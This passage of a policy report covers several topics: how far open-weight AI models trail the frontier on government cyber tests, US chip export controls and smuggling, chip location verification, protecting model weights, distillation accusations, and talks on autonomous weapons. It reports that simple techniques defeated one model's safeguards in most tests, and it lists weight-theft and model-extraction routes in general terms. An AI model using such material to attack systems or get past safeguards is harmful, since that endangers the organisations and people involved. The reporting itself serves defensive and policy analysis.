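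The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of the gap between open-weight and frontier models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. One test had 70 short tasks, the easiest meant for a data analyst with no security training and the hardest for experts. The other was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

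On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. AISI concluded that the two models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released through most of 2025. V4-Pro was probably further behind on the simulated network, where it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier when it was released.

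AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months behind the best could complete tasks roughly 36 to 55 per cent as long. Mythos Preview then exceeded the trend, and AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its July result how soon open-weight models would make the same jump.

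Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, another Chinese model, shows that progress can be uneven. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers report that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. But when they asked it to write exploits for 41 known flaws, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading models did so for about 20.

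Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The company held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such a finding, but the security company Irregular also reported that the model refused none of the offensive tasks it was given.

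Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ and depend heavily on the choice of test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology put it at about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of cyber tests by the research organisation Epoch AI. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos in 14 per cent, which suggests almost no gap. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

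### What defenders can do with a few months

During the delay, defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws before attackers have comparable tools. British government pilots used advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in public systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. But someone must write a patch for each flaw, and the owners of the affected computers must install it. WannaCry spread 59 days after Microsoft released its patch and NotPetya 105 days after, yet both infected many unprotected computers.

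Suppose Arden's software companies need *F* days to find and patch a flaw, and half of the remaining vulnerable computers receive the patch every *h* days. If attackers obtain a comparable model after *L* days, the share still vulnerable is

(1/2)^((*L* − *F*)/*h*)

With *F* at 90 and *h* at 30, a lag of four months (120 days) leaves half the computers exposed, while seven months (210 days) leaves about 6 per cent. If owners install patches faster and *h* falls to 10, the four-month lag leaves 12.5 per cent exposed. But attackers may not need to wait for the model, because they can compare the patched program with the old one to see what changed, as Soviet readers did with two editions of the Smyth Report.

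The most recent tests suggest that defenders should hurry. In December 2026 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, although the network had no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff defended the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

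Haigh expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027 and advises organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours. Much of the other work does not depend on advanced AI. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88 per cent of incidents at large British organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. A longer delay does not help with old machines that nobody can patch, which Haigh advises organisations to replace or take off the internet.

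## AI chips and model weights, 2018–2026

To train an advanced AI model, a developer needs chips, data, methods that work and staff who can apply them. Training produces the model's weights, and anyone who obtains the weights can skip most of that work.

Weights are a computer file, so a thief can copy them at almost no cost, and the copy works as well as the original. The same is true of data, program code and written methods, many of which companies publish anyway. Each chip has to be manufactured, and very few factories can make the best ones. A rival can hire staff but not copy them, and they hold much of the tacit knowledge, such as how to tell why a training run on thousands of chips has started to go wrong.

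A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable disk. A thief could run one copy on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 1,128 gigabytes of memory between them. Training the model may have taken tens of thousands of chips, and offering it to a whole army or to millions of customers would take thousands. Stealing the weights therefore saves the cost of training, but the thief still needs chips to use the model widely.

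### Thresholds and the chips designed to fit them

The United States has concentrated on chips because they are the hardest ingredient of AI to copy. In 2018 Congress gave the Commerce Department a permanent legal basis for export controls, and American officials began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced machines for printing circuits. In 2019 the department restricted sales to the Chinese technology company Huawei. In October 2022 it restricted the sale of all chips above certain performance thresholds, and of equipment for making them, to any buyer in China.

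The 2022 thresholds combined a chip's calculating speed with the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, kept the first, reduced the second and sold the result in China. In October 2023 the department dropped the data test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

*TPP* = *trillions of operations per second* × *bits in each number*

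Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400 but very fast memory. Like the export version of Russia's Iskander missile, the H20 stayed under the limit and kept much of its value, because fast memory often matters more than fast arithmetic for running a trained model. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers probably bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, when the department began to require licences for them.

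The 2023 revision also stopped companies from exporting advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not clearly cover renting the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, partly so that Chinese companies could use the chips remotely.

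In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country, with easier terms for close allies. It was also the first American rule to control model weights, though only those of closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

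### The H200 and the rules in December 2026

President Donald Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, a faster version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included testing in the United States, a 25 per cent tariff, and a cap on exports at half the quantity sold to American customers.

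Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that by May the department had approved 272,000 chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, citing licensing records that a congressional committee released in November. Tencent received permission for 150,000 of them, although the Pentagon had already listed it as a company linked to China's military. Approvals for all customers totalled more than 879,000 chips, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). China itself held up many of the deliveries. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland when Nvidia announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

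Two days later a new rule on rented computing power took effect. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is low enough to cover any of these companies training a leading model and many with much smaller plans.

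The rule also requires licences for most chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the entry on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States therefore restricts the chips used to produce model weights, but its export control list no longer has an entry specifically for the weights.

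Companies may challenge the rule in court. The bureau maintains that supplying chips for mainly Chinese remote use has been illegal since 2023. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier advised companies that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, and that it had supported a bill to extend its powers.

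Congress was considering stricter controls in early December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence act, which had not yet passed. One would block sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Another would further restrict chipmaking equipment, and the third concerned the location of chips.

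### How many chips were smuggled

Smugglers mostly rely on diversion, as Richard Müller did to get computers to the Soviet Union. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server manufacturer Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment through a front company, although the indictment states only that $510 million worth reached China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites.

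In November 2026 the US government confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. It had announced no charges against the company, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, though the government had charged 17 people in six other cases. Megaspeed says it obeys all laws, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

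Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up such cases in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing performance. Publicly alleged cases totalled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the true total was 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent chance that it lay between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China and investigators found 80 per cent of all smuggling, the total would be 250,000. If they found only 10 per cent, it would be 2 million. Epoch AI considers both detection rates possible and uses a middle value of 25 per cent. It bases that value partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling. It also makes a second estimate from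 the number of dealers in China and the quantities they handle, then averages the two estimates.

CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, had estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, but possibly as few as 10,000 or as many as several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is similar, but Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Customs records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' records of the same trade often differ, but seldom by this much.

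Finished chips are only part of the problem. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

### Checking a chip's location

American investigators have hidden tracking devices in some server shipments, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). These devices work for a few suspicious shipments, but a permanent location check on millions of chips would have to use the chips themselves. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite navigation would not work, because its signals seldom penetrate a data centre and a smuggler can fake them.

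The main alternative measures how long a chip takes to reply. A trusted server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip signs the reply with a secret key that identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies after *t* milliseconds can be no farther away than

*d* = 300 × *t* / 2

kilometres. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 1,900 km away, and a reply from there would take more than 12 milliseconds. An owner can delay the reply and make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the method reveals neither the chip's exact position nor the data it is processing.

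A smuggler can still disconnect the chip, and the authorities would then know only that it had stopped replying. Someone who extracted the secret key could also answer from another machine. Even a chip in its approved location may be doing work for a customer in Beijing. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal, estimated that a software system would cost under $1 million over several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, is less optimistic about the cost and warns of serious shortcomings, but favours timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads.

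Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking cannot work at scale because chips sit inside servers on complicated networks. This is a reasonable objection to tracking every chip continuously, but a weaker one to occasional checks that estimate distance from response time. A slow network can make a chip that is where it should be look suspicious, but it cannot make a smuggled one appear closer than it is.

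No American law required any of this in early December 2026. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills attached to the defence act, would require some mechanism for detecting diversion. The Commerce Department could choose timed replies, company declarations or inspections, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman, a self-described non-specialist, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the March text called for "periodic" inspections, which would give owners time to move things. The IAEA's Additional Protocol reduces the same problem by allowing visits at short notice.

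Nvidia's industry association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet them. At the end of November Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its own location software. Buyers worry about what else such software could do. At the end of July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause that bars interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch.

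### Do the controls slow China or push it to build its own?

The best evidence that controls slow China is Huawei's production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power (880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million). The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

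This is stronger evidence than a gap between two companies, because the bottlenecks are things that the United States and its allies restrict. China cannot buy the machines that print the smallest circuits, and American rules have also covered high-bandwidth memory since December 2024. But the figures measure only the supply of chips. Chinese companies could also rent processors abroad, at least until November 2026, and they have learned to train good models with fewer chips.

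Nvidia and some American officials argue that export controls give Chinese manufacturers a protected market. Huawei's output of AI chips has almost doubled since 2025, and Chinese memory companies are expanding quickly. Andrew Lohn told a commission that advises Congress on China that Beijing apparently preferred to promote domestic chips even if that meant shortages, and might also fear depending on technology that another country could cut off (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*, 2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, said that China had largely refused Nvidia's H200 chips before the company stopped shipping them (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026).

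Both sides can cite those refusals. The controls may have convinced Chinese leaders that American supply was unreliable, in which case reopening sales came too late. But the refusals also suggest that Beijing would now favour its own manufacturers whatever Washington allowed, and it had been subsidising them since 2014, long before the chip rules. The controls have probably encouraged a shift to Chinese chips, though a slow one. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's chips will still be three to four years behind Nvidia's in 2030.

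### Protecting the weights

A state that cannot get enough chips has more reason to steal a finished model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Sella Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways someone might do this, from exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords to bribing employees, compromising suppliers and physically breaking in. Many had precedents in other industries.

Nevo and colleagues grade defences by the attackers they should be able to stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 should stop professionals making a modest effort. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders. Level 4 should stop most operations by leading intelligence services, and Level 5 should stop the most capable states' top-priority operations. They thought Level 5 was not yet achievable and would take years of research and help from governments. The earlier steps they propose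 are more ordinary, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and hiring outsiders to try to steal them.

The size of the file helps the defender. Arden's terabyte of weights would take more than nine days to transfer out at 10 million bits a second, but only a little over two hours at a billion. A company that limits outgoing traffic from the computers holding the weights therefore has more time to notice a theft, unless the thief carries the weights out on a disk.

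Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had adopted such limits and now required two people to approve certain kinds of access. It claimed protection against most criminals and corporate spies, which is roughly RAND's Level 3, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. In its February 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind recommended that the whole industry adopt Level 2 for several dangerous abilities and Level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations don't show what level the company itself had reached. None of the leading laboratories is known to have claimed Level 5.

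No state is publicly known to have stolen a leading laboratory's model weights, though a successful theft might leave no trace. In 2023 someone leaked Meta's first Llama model within about a week of its release to approved researchers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and the software that connects them while he was working with Chinese companies. The documents contained methods, which a rival can use only if it has its own chips and engineers.

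### Copying by asking questions

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which doesn't require breaking into another company's systems. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from distilling their models to build competing ones.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By October it had accused seven companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives Anthropic's new totals: more than 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot between May and July, 3.4 million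 for Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) in June and July, and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in fourteen days. At the end of September OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

The accused companies have said little. None of the first three had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not answer the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a former research head at SenseTime, another of the seven companies, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and that nobody has independently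 published logs or account records to support the most recent claims.

The American companies have a commercial interest in the accusations, and outsiders cannot check the totals. But the companies hold the account records, and two competitors have described similar behaviour. Anthropic says new defences have cut distillation by 90 to 99 per cent. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, the company expects copiers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, and admits it has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to evade its defences.

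The copier gets examples of what the stronger model does, but not its weights, original training data or chips, or the reasons behind the developer's choices. It also needs a capable model of its own to train. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had averaged 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text), they would have totaled about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its 2024 V3 model on 14.8 trillion, roughly fifty times as many. Each token from the exchanges could still be far more useful, because the exchanges would show worked solutions to hard problems. A company that relied on them alone would have trouble overtaking its source, much as the engineers who copied the Sidewinder also copied its faults.

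### Published models and their military users

Much of the spread happens through open-weight models, which any government can download without theft, distillation or a license. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about four months on general ability. Stolen weights would therefore give a thief an advantage over freely downloadable models for at most about four months, unless open-weight developers fall further behind or stop publishing.

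Armed forces have used published models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from the army's main research academy, had adapted Meta's Llama to gather and process military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not practically enforce this in China. Meta said that one outdated model hardly mattered, and within days it allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. In October 2025 Reuters described a dozen Chinese military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek's models, and an unmanned vehicle from the state arms company Norinco that used one of those models. Tenders and trade-fair displays show what an army wants to buy, which may differ from what its soldiers use.

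### What a captured device gives away

The largest models run in guarded data centres, so an army will not find one in a wreck, but it may find a smaller one in a drone, such as those that carried Nvidia's Jetson computers. The easiest way to get the model is to read its file. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues reported that 41 per cent of the machine-learning mobile apps they found left their models unprotected. They also recovered models from two-thirds of the apps that tried to protect them.

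A chip has to decrypt an encrypted model file to use it, and a working chip gives off faint radio signals that depend on its calculations. In *TPUXtract* (2024), Ashley Kurian and colleagues at North Carolina State University measured these signals on a small commercial Google chip. They recovered the model's architecture (the type, size and settings of each layer) with 99.91 per cent accuracy, but not its weights. They needed physical access to a working device, laboratory instruments, and a similar chip to run their own models for comparison. In *BarraCUDA*, Péter Horváth and colleagues did recover weights from small Jetson computers, after a great many measurements under laboratory conditions.

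Extracting the model from a crashed drone would be harder. The drone might be damaged or fail to start, and anti-tamper measures might erase its keys. If Boria succeeded, it would have a small model for a narrow job, such as recognising vehicles, and it could probably train a similar one from published software. The captured model would be more useful for finding weaknesses in Arden's drones. Boria could test thousands of camouflage patterns on it to find ones the drones fail to recognise. If Arden knew about the loss, it could retrain the model.

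Most of the evidence on such attacks comes from laboratories. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called SABER to find out what the attacks could do in the field. It is assembling a team to combine electronic warfare with physical and computer attacks on AI-equipped ground vehicles and aircraft of the kind that American forces expect to deploy within a few years. DARPA's concerns include corrupted training data, printed patterns that mislead image recognition, and stolen models.

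### Are chips like plutonium?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that governments treat advanced AI chips like fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb. Governments would track each chip, license its movements and prevent smuggling. The comparison is attractive because chips, like fissile material, are physical objects that are hard to make and come from a few suppliers. Chips are also easier to count in some ways, because an inspector can check serial numbers exactly, as with sealed fuel rods.

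Hidden chips are harder to find than weapons-grade material because they emit no radiation that would identify them at a border, though a large data centre uses enough electricity to attract attention. Chips also have far more civilian uses, so strict accounting would affect many more companies.

AI chips also have no stable equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium. At 40 per cent of top speed, 100,000 H100s would complete 10²⁶ operations in about a month. But a 2024 study by Epoch AI researchers found that the computing power needed for a given level of language performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, 12,500 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time two years later. A regulator could concentrate on the largest groups of chips if the only aim were to preserve a lead over China, but preventing a specific dangerous ability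 would require tracking ever smaller groups.

A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is a reusable machine for making the dangerous product. A customer can also use a chip from another country, which is impossible with plutonium, and the November 2026 rule was an attempt to address this remote use. The biggest difference is in the product. A state that wants a second bomb has to produce more fissile material, but once Arden has trained a model, anyone with the file can copy it, and seizing the chips afterwards will not remove the model.

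## Agreements on autonomous weapons and military AI, 2013–2026

Governments that cannot stop an AI model from spreading can still try to agree on how armed forces may use it. They have talked longest about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members agreed in November 2013 to discuss the subject, and a formal group of government experts began work in 2017. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for their use. In 2023 they gave the experts until the end of 2026 to draft elements of an agreement.

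### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The deadline coincided with the convention's review conference in Geneva. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, had reported in September that the US and Russian governments might prevent an agreement. According to the news agency RBC-Ukraine, their delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before an attack.

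Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on a treaty. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but all 128 members have to agree to any decision. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Shortly after 4 a.m. on 21 November, the delegates settled for two more years of work to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

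Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The experts may recommend turning the instrument into a binding protocol, which goes slightly further than their previous task of only drafting elements. But Russia would also have to consent to the protocol, and nothing that happened in Geneva made its consent more likely.

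Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not require a person to approve each attack. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian. The summary lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, and China, Iran and Ukraine among those open to a protocol.

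China has said since 2018 that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it would give up little by supporting such a ban. Few commanders would want a weapon that meets the definition China gave in 2022, under which the unacceptable weapons are those that, among other things, nobody can switch off and that learn to do more than people expected.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that guarantees human control over the use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted in a statement that the conference had not agreed to negotiate. The ICRC wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its president repeated the demand for human control at the UN Security Council three days later.

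Some campaigners would rather negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the convention. Governments agreed treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 this way, so that no opponent could block them. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that states could conclude such a treaty in 15 months. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either of the earlier treaties, and five European countries bordering Russia left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026. A treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage other countries from buying them, but it would not bind the largest manufacturers unless they chose to join.

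### Declarations and summits

The UN General Assembly has supported new rules by large majorities. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India voting against and China abstaining. The United States voted in favour, but in November 2025 it joined Russia in opposing another resolution, which 156 countries supported in the Assembly's disarmament committee. A resolution calling for negotiations won the support of 163 countries in October 2026. These resolutions are recommendations, so no government has to act on them, however it voted.

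The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), that covers logistics, intelligence and planning as well as weapons. The United States and China endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in 2024, 61 countries supported a more detailed document, but China did not endorse it. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text. The United States and China did not.

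The United States launched its own political declaration at the Hague summit. Countries that endorse it promise to test military AI thoroughly, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most serious uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The first version also included a promise to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version, published in November 2023, omitted it.

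President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed in Peru in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An incident in September 1983 supports this principle. A Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. But the 2024 statement sets no limit on how much of the warning and planning a machine may do before a human decides, and a president with only a few minutes to decide may simply accept the machine's recommendation.

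After President Donald Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue. If an autonomous weapon attacked something by mistake, the government responsible could use the channel to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack, but the other government would have to decide whether to believe it. The channel would not impose any limits. American officials said that Trump and Xi had also discussed human control of autonomous weapons during the week of the Geneva conference.

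None of these promises is legally binding or provides for inspections. Countries remain bound by the general laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon. More than 170 have also joined a 1977 protocol that requires them to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but each country does its own checks and rarely publishes the results.

### Why some technologies are easier to limit

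Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, offer an explanation that starts from the technology. They ask two questions about a technology rather than merely calling it dual-use, which they consider unhelpful because almost everything armed forces use has some civilian counterpart.

The first concerns distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on whether the military version differs from the civilian one in how it looks, how it is made and where it is kept, and on how quickly someone could convert a civilian version. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, a state needs to see more to be sure that nobody is cheating.

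The second concerns integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many purposes have high integration. An inspector who examines one use of such a technology may learn about many others, because they share a design or a building, and this makes inspection more dangerous for the host. In Coe and Vaynman's earlier terms, low distinguishability increases the access that an agreement needs, and high integration reduces the access that governments will tolerate.

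| Technology | Main obstacle | Example | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | Few | Long-range missiles from about 1970 | Limits that satellites could check |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | Detecting cheating | Nuclear technology | Inspections of civilian plants |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | Protecting secrets | Warships | Naval limits in 1922 and 1930, without inspectors |
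| Hard to distinguish, wide use | Both | Space technology after 1970 | No limits on anti-satellite weapons |

To test this, Vaynman and Volpe compiled a list of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or vehicles for weapons since the industrial revolution, from firearms and railway guns to cyber weapons. They rated each technology as high or low on both measures and studied attempts to limit it. Because some technologies changed category over time, the list produced 29 cases. Sixteen were easy to distinguish but widely used, six were hard to distinguish but had narrow uses, and only two were both easy to distinguish and narrow in use.

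Limits on missiles became easier to negotiate once missiles could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviet government refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still used open launch pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspectors, and the two countries agreed on limits.

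The purpose of spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to identify over time. Early satellites had few uses, and analysts could usually tell what each was for. Later spacecraft could approach a satellite to repair it or to wreck it, and armed forces and companies came to depend on satellites for many kinds of work. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American space shuttle as a possible weapon, and the Americans could not prove that it was harmless without revealing more than they wished. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that the necessary inspections might disclose too much.

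Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". The other cases in it are cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, and biotechnology since 1953. Of these, states agreed to limit only biotechnology, in the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the same zone and suggest that governments regulate how other states use it instead of what they possess. But nobody can detect a violation of such rules until the harm is done.

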